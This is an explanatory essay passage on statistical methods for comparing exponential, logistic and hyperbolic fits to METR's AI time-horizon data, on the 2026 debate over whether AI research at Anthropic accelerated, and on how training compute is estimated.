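Noise in the human times can have a similar effect, since it mostly inflates the time horizons of the newest AI models. Applying Barry's rough 30% correction to the last three points of the worked series would reduce the slope from 3.0 to 2.8 doublings a year and lengthen the doubling time from 4.0 to 4.3 months. This bias makes growth look too fast, while giving harder tasks to stronger people makes it look too slow, and nobody knows which bias is larger. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data to test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks.

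## Fitting rival curves to the same time-horizon data

Every interval around a doubling time assumes that growth was exponential. Analysts can test that assumption by fitting several curves to the same time horizons and comparing the fits. But a curve with more parameters can fit the points more closely even when it is wrong, so analysts must decide how much better the fit has to be to justify the extra parameters.

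### How analysts compare fitted curves

The usual measure of fit is the residual sum of squares (RSS). On a log scale, a straight line has two parameters, a level and a slope. The log-quadratic curve adds a third, the curvature c. Setting c to zero gives the straight line, so the best log-quadratic curve never has a higher RSS than the best line. In a series of 15 AI models with perfectly steady growth, the unneeded third parameter still cuts the RSS by about 8% on average.

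The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this with a penalty. For a least-squares fit it is

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

where n is the number of points and k is the number of estimated quantities, including the size of the scatter. The analyst prefers the curve with the lower AIC. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k ln n, a heavier penalty for eight points or more. The corrected version, AICc, adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to the AIC, because plain AIC is too lenient in small samples.

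The line has k = 3 and the log-quadratic curve has k = 4. With 15 points, a rule selects the log-quadratic curve only if that curve reduces the RSS by a fraction greater than 1 − e^(−d/15), where d is the extra penalty for the added parameter. The last column of the table shows how often each rule would wrongly select the log-quadratic curve, bending either upward or downward, if growth were steady.

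| Rule | Extra penalty | Cut in RSS needed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2.0 | 12.5% | 22% |
| BIC | 2.7 | 16.5% | 15% |
| AICc | 3.8 | 22.5% | 9% |
| 5% significance test | | 28.3% | 5% |

If the log-quadratic curve cuts the RSS by 20%, it has a lower AIC and BIC than the line but a higher AICc. A more lenient criterion also detects real acceleration more often. If the pace in the worked series rises by 0.6 doublings a year each year, the log-quadratic curve will have the lower AIC about 40% of the time and the lower AICc about 25% of the time.

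BIC differences can also serve as rough Bayesian weights. If two curves start with equal odds, the odds after seeing the data are about e^(D/2) to 1 in favour of the one with the lower BIC, where D is the difference. If the line and the log-quadratic curve have the same RSS, D is ln 15 because the line has one parameter fewer, and the odds favour the line by √15 to 1, or about 79% to 21%.

Cross-validation scores each curve on held-out data instead of applying a penalty. An analyst can leave out one AI model at a time, but 13 of the 15 fall between earlier and later models, so this mostly tests how well a curve predicts values between known points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a method closer to forecasting. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early part of METR's data, predicted the time horizons of later AI models, then added one observation to the fit and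 repeated the process. It did the same for three other measures of ability.

Epoch AI judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. Several accelerating curves did well on METR's data, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Six months is a short test for a forecast of several years. In the worked series, the line and a log-quadratic curve with c of 0.3 differ by 0.8 doublings six months after the data end and by three doublings after two years.

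These comparisons are valid only if the analyst scores every curve on the same data points and scale. Two of the best-known challenges to METR's exponential didn't meet this condition.

### METR's case for the exponential

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the current version of METR's original paper, fits exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves to time horizons from 2019 to early 2025. The exponential curve accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the time horizons (R² ≥ 0.96). The linear and hyperbolic curves fit poorly.

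A rough calculation shows why a simple hyperbola fails. If its exponent is 1, it doubles each time the time left until it reaches infinity halves. The time horizon rose from a second or two for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet six years later, about 11 doublings. To fit both points, the hyperbola would have to reach infinity about a day after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release. A larger exponent would allow a later date.

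The high R² is weaker evidence for exponential growth than it seems, because any strong trend produces one. A straight line fitted to the worked series typically has an R² of about 0.96. If growth had sped up from 1.6 to 4.4 doublings a year, the line's R² would still be about 0.95.

Kwa and colleagues also considered curves with more parameters, including a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the time horizon grows exponentially. On a log plot, this curve can bend upward or stay almost straight, so it can fit at least as well as the exponential. But with only 12 frontier AI models, they thought extra parameters would be more likely to overfit than to improve predictions. This preference for simplicity is a sensible reason to use the exponential as a default, but it doesn't show that growth has no curvature.

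A logistic curve with a high enough ceiling is almost identical to an exponential over the range of the data, so METR goes too far when it calls a logistic curve a poor fit, on its web page of time horizons, because growth shows no sign of slowing. METR's better argument is that when the data cover only the left side of the S, small differences in the points can produce very different ceilings. This makes a fitted ceiling unreliable, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

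### A ceiling of about three and a half hours

In a preprint dated 9 February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve whose inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months earlier. They reported a mean squared error of 27 for this curve and 340 for METR's exponential. These figures must be in squared minutes, because no time horizon in their data reached three hours, so the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes.

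The seemingly decisive gap depends heavily on the scale used to measure errors. The logistic curve was fitted by minimising squared errors in the time horizons themselves, while METR had fitted its exponential to their logarithms. The table shows how much a prediction that is 25% too high adds to the total error on each scale.

| AI model | Time horizon | Added error, squared minutes | Added error, squared doublings |
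|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 5 | 0.10 |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 96 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 1,170 | 0.10 |

When errors are measured in squared minutes, a miss on GPT-5 counts as much as about 220 misses of the same percentage on GPT-4o. The exponential's total error over 15 AI models is about 5,100 squared minutes, roughly what a single 71-minute miss on one of the newest models would produce. The measure therefore mostly tests how well a curve fits the last few points, and METR had not fitted its exponential to minimize this error.

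The two errors can't be validly compared with the AIC formula, because that calculation would assume that errors are about the same size in minutes for every AI model. This assumption is clearly wrong, since time horizons range from seconds for GPT-2 to more than two hours for GPT-5. The calculation would misleadingly make the logistic curve appear tens of millions of times better supported, even after the penalty for its extra parameter.

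The date of the inflection point and two known time horizons are enough to estimate the ceiling. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 59 minutes, came out 102 days before the inflection point, and GPT-5, at 137 minutes, came out 62 days after it. If K is the ceiling and r the initial growth rate per day, a logistic curve through both points must satisfy

59 = K/(1 + e^(102r)) and 137 = K/(1 + e^(−62r))

The solution is r = 0.0094 and K = 213 minutes, or just over three and a half hours. Ge and colleagues' curve may not pass exactly through these two points, so its ceiling may be slightly different.

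METR had already measured one AI model above that ceiling. In December 2025 it added Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models in the fit, to its chart. METR gives its time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, but the confidence interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the estimate didn't rule out the ceiling. On 20 February, eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. The corrected estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes is 1.8 doublings above the ceiling, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is one and a half times the ceiling. METR measured Opus 4.6 on the newer task set, but a change of tasks is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

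*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, lists the logistic forecast first among S-curves declared too early. Its criticism of that forecast's ceiling is fair, but Claude Opus 4.6's measured time horizon does not rule out a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 hours, or any other ceiling well above the latest measurement.

Ge and colleagues also claimed less than the criticism suggests. They said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast. They described continued exponential growth as plausible and acknowledged that the comparison of errors was unfair. But they also wrote that the data did not support exponential growth, which goes further than their evidence. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but the aim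 in its abstract is just as modest.

Their second fit shows how uncertain the timing was. It multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning, and the inflection point for reasoning falls on 6 June 2026, exactly a year later than the single curve's. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so METR's February measurement was much weaker evidence against it.

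### A hyperbola that lost on a fair comparison

An earlier LessWrong post made the same mistake with scales but reached the opposite conclusion. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* appeared soon after METR published GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025. It fitted hyperbolas with several exponents and reported that even the simplest had a third of the mean squared error of an exponential. A commenter, gjm, read the code and found that it fitted the hyperbolas to the time horizons but the exponential to their logarithms.

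When gjm also fitted an exponential to the time horizons, the total error was 0.107, compared with 0.141 for a hyperbola with an exponent of 2. With that exponent fixed, both curves have two parameters, so neither needs a penalty for extra parameters. The exponential also fitted better on a log scale. The author agreed and added a correction to the top of the post, saying that the idea had no experimental support so far.

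The original results already contained a hint of this, because the hyperbola fitted better as its exponent rose. The table gives the date when each fitted hyperbola becomes infinite and its implied doubling time at GPT-5's release.

| Fitted curve | Infinite date | Doubling time in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, exponent 1 | 6 November 2025 | 2.1 months |
| Hyperbola, exponent 2 | 6 May 2026 | 3.1 months |
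| Hyperbola, exponent 3 | 15 November 2026 | 3.5 months |
| Hyperbola, exponent 4 | 29 May 2027 | 3.8 months |
| Hyperbola, exponent 5 | 11 December 2027 | 3.9 months |
| gjm's exponential | none | 4.5 months |

A hyperbola becomes more like an exponential as its exponent rises and the date at which it reaches infinity moves later. If the fit keeps improving with higher exponents and later dates, that is evidence for less acceleration.

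The author preferred exponents no higher than 3, partly because exponents in similar physical systems are usually close to 1. The curves with exponents 1 and 2 reach infinity in November 2025 and May 2026 respectively, but AI models still had finite time horizons after both dates. Checking these dates is a stronger test than either comparison of errors, because nobody could have used the later measurements to choose the curve.

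The exponential curve fits best, but like Ge and colleagues' logistic curve, it mainly fits the largest values. Extended back to GPT-2, it gives a time horizon of about a twentieth of a second, while Kwa mentions values from half a second to three seconds in a note for METR. Its doubling time of 4.5 months describes recent growth rather than growth over the whole six years.

The result can also depend on how the analyst defines a time horizon. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, another LessWrong post, defines it relative to human performance instead of at a fixed success rate, and uses AIC and theoretical arguments to favour a hyperbola for that measure. Its author still thinks METR's own measure is probably exponential. AIC can compare curves fitted to the same measure, but it can't show which measure is better to forecast.

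### Four curves that nearly tie

Moss made the most careful of these comparisons in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Moss estimated the abilities of the AI models, the difficulty of the tasks and the trend together in one Bayesian fit, whereas METR fits a trend to time horizons it has already estimated. Unlike METR's method, Moss's allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

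Moss measured ability on a scale that is linear in the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line in ability over time means exponential growth in time horizons. The other three curves were a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. Moss fitted all four curves to the same data with the same assumptions about tasks, so the comparison avoids the mismatch of scales.

The score, ELPD-LOO, estimates how well a fit predicts results left out of it by summing the log probabilities it gave them. The four scores were at most about 6 points apart. The curves also had almost the same Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the actual result.

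A tie on this kind of score is not surprising. Analysts usually leave out one AI model's result on one task at a time. If Moss did the same, the fit could still estimate that AI model's ability well from its results on all the other tasks. Such a test gives a lot of evidence about the assumptions on tasks, but little about which trend future AI models will follow.

The curves' forecasts differ far more than their fit scores. The power law reaches 125-year tasks in June 2030, six months after the quadratic and two years before the straight line. The power law can bend up or down, and Moss found that an upward bend fitted the data better. But this doesn't rule out a ceiling, because the curve that levels off fitted about as well.

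Moss also fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. A Bayesian fit starts from a prior, a range of values that the analyst considers plausible before using the data, and updates it to a posterior. The posterior for the date was almost the same as the prior, so the estimated date mostly reflects Moss's assumptions rather than the data.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to 2019, while Moss had used only the newer task set. Kwa expected most of the curves to fit the earlier years badly, and the straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend to fit best. The objection was reasonable, because curvature is usually much easier to see in a longer series.

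Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined data, and their scores were even closer, at most about 3 points apart. The longer series didn't separate the curves because it has a visible kink at about the point where the newer data begin, and no single smooth curve fits it well. Moss still prefers to use only the newer data, because the early points may carry little information about current growth. That choice is defensible, but it discards the years most useful for measuring long-run curvature.

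Korenblit, who replied to the same post, fitted a line with one break, which Moss had not tried because the fits took too long to run. The break fell in early 2024, when the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14. This curve received 64% of the Bayesian stacking weight. Stacking weights the predictions of several curves so that their combination best predicts held-out data. The 64% is therefore the broken line's share of the best combination, not the probability that it is right.

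### How the prior decides a tie

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each curve by its likelihood, which is how probable the curve makes the data. Moss writes that "your priors rule here," meaning that the posterior probabilities stay close to the prior ones when the likelihoods are nearly equal.

Suppose two analysts treat the worked series as a time horizon that began at 5 minutes. They agree that the data are 1.5 times as probable under a log-quadratic curve with c of 0.3 as under the exponential, and 0.8 times as probable under a logistic curve that has reached 25% of its ceiling. Analyst A expects AI to speed up AI research and gives the log-quadratic curve a prior of 60%. Analyst B expects practical limits and gives the logistic curve a prior of 50%. The last column shows each analyst's forecast for two years after the data end, averaged on a log scale.

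| | Exponential | Log-quadratic | Logistic | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of each curve | 965 hours | 7,700 hours | 43 hours | |
| Relative likelihood | 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | |
| Analyst A, before | 30% | 60% | 10% | 2,460 hours |
| Analyst A, after | 23% | 70% | 6% | 3,430 hours |
| Analyst B, before | 40% | 10% | 50% | 250 hours |
| Analyst B, after | 42% | 16% | 42% | 360 hours |

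The data raise both forecasts by about half a doubling, but analyst A's is still 9.5 times as high as analyst B's, compared with 9.8 times at the start. Analyst A calculates a 94% chance of month-long tasks (167 hours) within the two years, while analyst B calculates 58%. Neither has made a mistake, and fitting the same 15 points more carefully would not make their forecasts agree.

Real forecasts depend on such choices too. In the AI Futures Project's forecast, one parameter sets how quickly successive doublings become easier. According to Kwa's note for METR, changing it can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

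Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's law as a default prior for people who don't know what drives a trend. Under this law, a trend that has already lasted *a* years has a *t*/(*a* + *t*) chance of ending within the next *t* years. Even this prior depends on a judgement about when the trend started. If the AI trend began in 2019, it had lasted seven years by 2026, so its chance of ending within two more years was 2/9, or 22%. But if the current trend began at Korenblit's break in early 2024, it had lasted only a little over two years, and the chance was nearly one half.

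New data can distinguish the curves when the existing data are inconclusive. Suppose the logistic curve in the example is right, and six more AI models come out over the next year. If an analyst had written down the forecasts from the logistic curve and the best-fitting line beforehand, the six new points would typically favour the logistic curve by nearly 20,000 to 1. If the analyst instead refitted the line to all 21 points, the odds would be only about 40 to 1, because the line would tilt to follow the slowdown.

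## Telling a single jump from a lasting acceleration

Most of the curves compared so far are smooth, but growth can also change abruptly. Korenblit's line for METR's data had a break in early 2024, and in 2026 researchers argued over whether there had been another. An abrupt change may be a single jump, after which growth returns to its old pace, or it may be the start of a faster trend. It is hard to tell which from the first few AI models after the change.

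### Three departures from a straight line

Let y again be the base-2 logarithm of the quantity, and let τ be the date of the change, called the breakpoint. Before τ, y = a + bt. After τ, the three simplest possibilities are:

- a jump: y = a + bt + J
- a new slope: y = a + bt + d(t − τ)
- a rising slope: y = a + bt + c(t − τ)²

A jump brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, J/b years, and doesn't change the doubling time. A single increase in slope shortens the doubling time, which then stays constant. If the slope keeps rising, growth becomes superexponential. A jump can also coincide with a change of slope, which adds both J and d(t − τ) to the trend.

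The table shows three ways the worked series, which grows by three doublings a year, could continue after a breakpoint. The series could jump by half a doubling, switch to a slope of 4.5 doublings a year, or have its slope rise from 3 to 6 doublings a year in the first six months and keep rising at that rate. The figures are doublings above the old line.

| Months after the change | Jump | New slope | Rising slope |
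|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 18 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 6.75 |

The worked series gains an AI model about every two months, so an analyst has three new points after six months. Until then, the columns differ by at most 0.42 doublings, less than the scatter of a single point. Even an analyst who knew the old line exactly, and only had to choose between the jump and the new slope, would choose correctly 64% of the time. A year later, with nine new points, the same analyst would almost always choose correctly. By then the quantity would be 1.4 times the old line's value if it had jumped, 4.8 times if the slope had changed once, and 108 times if the slope had kept rising.

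Showing that the slope changed at all takes about as long. With three points after the breakpoint, the standard error of d is about 1.1 doublings a year, and a test at the 5% level would detect the new slope about one time in four. With nine points, the standard error is about 0.4, and the test would detect it more than nine times in ten.

### Choosing the break date

These figures hold only if the analyst knew the breakpoint in advance. Analysts usually put the break where the points on the chart seem to bend, which makes a false alarm much more likely.

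If growth in the worked series never changed, a 5% test for a new slope at a date fixed beforehand would give a false alarm one time in twenty. If the analyst tries every date from the third AI model to the thirteenth and keeps the most significant result, the rate rises to about one in six. The same search for a jump gives a false alarm more than a third of the time. The estimated size of a jump depends heavily on the few points either side of it, so each new date adds an almost independent chance of a false alarm. Choosing the date by eye is also a search, even if the analyst then runs only one test, because the analyst has already passed over the less striking dates.

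An analyst can use a stricter threshold to compensate for searching for a break date, or define the break using something other than the plotted data. Epoch AI did the latter when it compared eight curves. On three of its four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The reasoning models had both a jump and a slope two to three times as steep. Each point is assigned to a line by type of model, so nobody has to pick a date, although Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models had done well. On the fourth measure, built from coding tasks that allow five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best.

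Even a real change can be hard to date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration on the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Epoch AI regards the two as consistent, although they are six months apart and the first is more than twice as large.

### The spring debate over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The company tracks its models on the AECI, its own version of the ECI that includes internal benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post on the announcement, estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. A gain of 8 points had previously taken about six months.

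Anthropic calculated the change of slope for different breakpoints, and two of them gave very different answers:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The second ratio depends on one later AI model. One point isn't enough to tell a jump from a new slope, because either can fit it exactly. An error in that point also has a large effect on a slope measured over so short a time. Epoch AI's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on Epoch's own index extends about 3 points either way, and an error of 3 points in Mythos's score would change a two-month slope by 18 points a year.

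Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and fell on the old trend. This suggests that the jump was confined to Mythos, but it is weak evidence against faster research, because Mythos may have arrived too late to help build Opus 4.7. According to the post, Mythos was probably an outlier.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought the most plausible explanations for the apparent acceleration were a fluke, catching up or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests the model is about five times as large. Such a large increase brings future gains forward, but a company can't repeat it every few months, so it would be a jump in the sense above.

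Anthropic may have been catching up with other developers, since it had lagged on the ECI. When an outside analyst converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, Mythos fell roughly on the trend for all developers. The conversion compared Mythos with other companies' models, but it wasn't a second measurement of Mythos because, as a commenter on Todd's post pointed out, it used the same data as Anthropic's chart. Some cybersecurity tests also put Mythos near the trend. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos scored 83.1% on the CyberGym benchmark, almost exactly on the predicted trend line, against 81.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

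Those who suspected that research had sped up could cite an informal poll, with 130 responses, in which Anthropic's technical staff put their productivity with Mythos at about four times what it would be without AI. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, called a true fourfold speed-up of their labour very unlikely. Progress also speeds up less than staff productivity does, because experiments need computing power too. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt put that factor at about 1.75, and Todd, who thought the true productivity gain was nearer 1.6, arrived at 1.2.

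Whatever the right figure is, it describes help from Mythos, but Anthropic had only older AI models to help it build Mythos. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, though it would not publish the details.

Todd also named a test in advance, which was whether the next one or two big releases would be above trend as well.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

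METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

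They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AI models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. On the AECI, scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of analysis, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

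The later data also settle much of the spring argument about the breakpoint. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread, puts the slope of the recent line on METR's chart at about 29 points a year. Anthropic had calculated almost exactly the same slope, 28.8, with a break at Claude Opus 4.5 in April, before most of 2026's AI models existed. The breakpoint that gave a steeper slope, 67.4 points a year, would have implied a rise of 34 points in the six months after Mythos instead of about 14.

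METR's case against a single jump depended on unreleased AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased models are not. Including the latest of the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

A few extra months mattered because the gap between the two predictions grows with time. AI models released six months after Mythos should have scored about 8 points more than Mythos if growth returned to the old slope after a pure jump, and about 14 points more if it followed the new slope. This gap of nearly 7 points is more than twice the 3-point error suggested above for one AI model. A month or two after Mythos, the gap would have been smaller than that error.

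The extra data points add less evidence than the same number of independent points would, though. Two of the unreleased AI models on the chart share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same underlying model, in which case their errors are probably similar. The slope also looks steeper if an analyst dates released AI models by their release and unreleased ones by when they were ready, because this moves the newest data points to the left. At 29 points a year, a two-month shift is equivalent to a difference of nearly 5 points in score.

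Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could accelerate other developers. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say where they relied on redacted material. It also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

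### Other readings of the same chart

dprkay redrew METR's chart with other trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the slope also becomes steeper, at 1.63 times the slope before Mythos. In another version the steeper slope starts ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to affect research, and the ratio is 1.69. METR itself got 1.4 when it included AI models from all developers.

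The table shows how much extra progress each reading implies over the following year, measured in months at the old pace. The comparison is rough because the old slope ends in October 2025 in METR's analysis and at Mythos in dprkay's.

| Reading | Pace relative to old slope | Extra progress in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Single jump, slope unchanged | 1.0 | 0 months |
| New slope, all developers | 1.4 | 5 months |
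| Jump at Mythos and new slope | 1.63 | 8 months |
| Jump at Mythos, new slope ten weeks later | 1.69 | 8 months |
| New slope, Anthropic only | 1.9 | 11 months |

A one-year forecast depends much more on whether the slope changed than on whether there was also a jump. Adding a jump to METR's reading removes about three months of extra progress from the forecast, while assuming the slope did not change removes eleven.

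METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its AI models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the 1.4 less reliable.

The slope also depends on which Anthropic models are included. A line through the Opus models alone rises by 34.8 points a year in recent months, faster than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos line. At these rates the two lines would soon cross, so the slopes can't both last. dprkay suggests that the Opus models were partly catching up because Anthropic could now train them on the output of Mythos. In that case, the Opus slope, which is the steepest on the chart, is temporary.

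dprkay also raises the possibility that the whole change is noise that happens to match what people expected. The error bars are large, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the index, points out that few benchmarks are hard enough to place an AI model like Mythos precisely. But the result was not what everyone expected. METR's own team had not predicted a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Noise is also hard to square with the close match between the slope calculated in April and the one in November. A change of slope at Anthropic is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

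### Why the slope changed

The slope alone doesn't show why growth sped up. Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets separate conditions for speed and cause in its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

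Cotra takes METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In August the company had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's AI models had crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July. The scores have a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below 2. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future AI models rather than on what it had observed.

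METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI help alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, although even the most aggressive of their own forecasts had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance. Applying the same 80% share to METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 gives a range of 1.2 to 2.6, which doesn't include uncertainty about the share itself.

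According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This rules out one rival explanation for the new slope, though dprkay thinks a single jump from a larger AI model may still be possible. Hiring is another possible cause. Two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned it, one as the biggest factor.

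nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, proposed a more specific alternative after METR's assessment appeared. When growth on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, the change came from OpenAI, which had begun training reasoning models on a large scale. Anthropic's AI models showed no such break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company had sped up once, so the second break might be the same change in training methods, reaching Anthropic later. No one had credited AI coding assistants with the first break, because they weren't good enough at the time.

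This explanation fits the lower figure for all developers, since a company that is catching up improves faster than the field. A one-off change in method should produce a new constant slope, which is how nostalgebraist describes both companies' scores after their breaks. If AI models speed up research and so produce better AI models, the slope should keep rising. dprkay suspects that it has risen, from about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 to about twice the old pace only recently. The first table in this section shows that a few AI models provide little evidence about whether the slope is still rising.

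METR partly agrees with the sceptics, because it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Both accounts could be right at different times if new training methods started the faster trend and AI help now sustains it. The chart would look the same whatever the cause, so distinguishing the causes takes evidence about how the research was done, and most of that evidence is redacted. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) says METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause.

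Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about its own work a few weeks earlier. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. This resembles the "larger AI model" explanation of Mythos in the spring, and a single model above the trend is just as inconclusive here. The two companies may actually differ, since one can speed up without the other. They also use different indices, so a ratio from one can't be checked against the other.

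On 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also linked self-improvement to the faster launch schedule. A company can release models more often without progressing faster if each release is a smaller improvement. Epoch AI interpolates between releases in some of its fits for this reason.

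Kavukcuoglu was talking about a cause of progress, so his remark doesn't contradict the October report, which was about the slope. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep its index rising at the same rate. AI could then be a major factor in progress while the line on the log scale stayed straight.

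## Growth in training compute and in users

Much of the dispute over 2026 concerns scores on an index, where the value of a point depends on how researchers built the scale. Training compute and user numbers avoid that problem because they are counts of arithmetic operations and of people, so a doubling means the same at any level. But developers keep most training runs secret, and a company's weekly user figure only approximates a count of people.

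### How outsiders estimate training compute

When a developer publishes an AI model's size and the amount of training data, analysts can count the operations. For a standard language model the rule is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the AI model, and tokens are the pieces of text it processes in training, including repeats. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and four more to learn from.

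Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents its database of AI models, also describes a way to estimate training compute from hardware. The method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice, typically 30 to 50%. Training ImageGPT, for example, took about 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. At 30% of peak speed, that makes 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

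If a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. It fits an S-curve to the scores of AI models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find how much compute would produce the other model's scores. Epoch AI did this for 11 AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method assumes that all the models use compute about equally efficiently. If a developer has found better training methods, its models score higher for the same compute, and the estimate is too high.

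Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they could be, with 90% confidence:

| Grade | Range either way | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 1.6 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 3.3 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 5.0 |

GPT-4 has the lowest grade because Epoch AI had to rely on secondhand reports of its hardware and training time. Even estimates with the top grade have a standard error of about one doubling, which is twice the scatter in the worked series.

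### A steady trend since 2020

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, or doubling times of 6.0 to 4.6 months. The total increase is about 10,000-fold, or 13 doublings, so the trend is clear despite the large errors in individual estimates.

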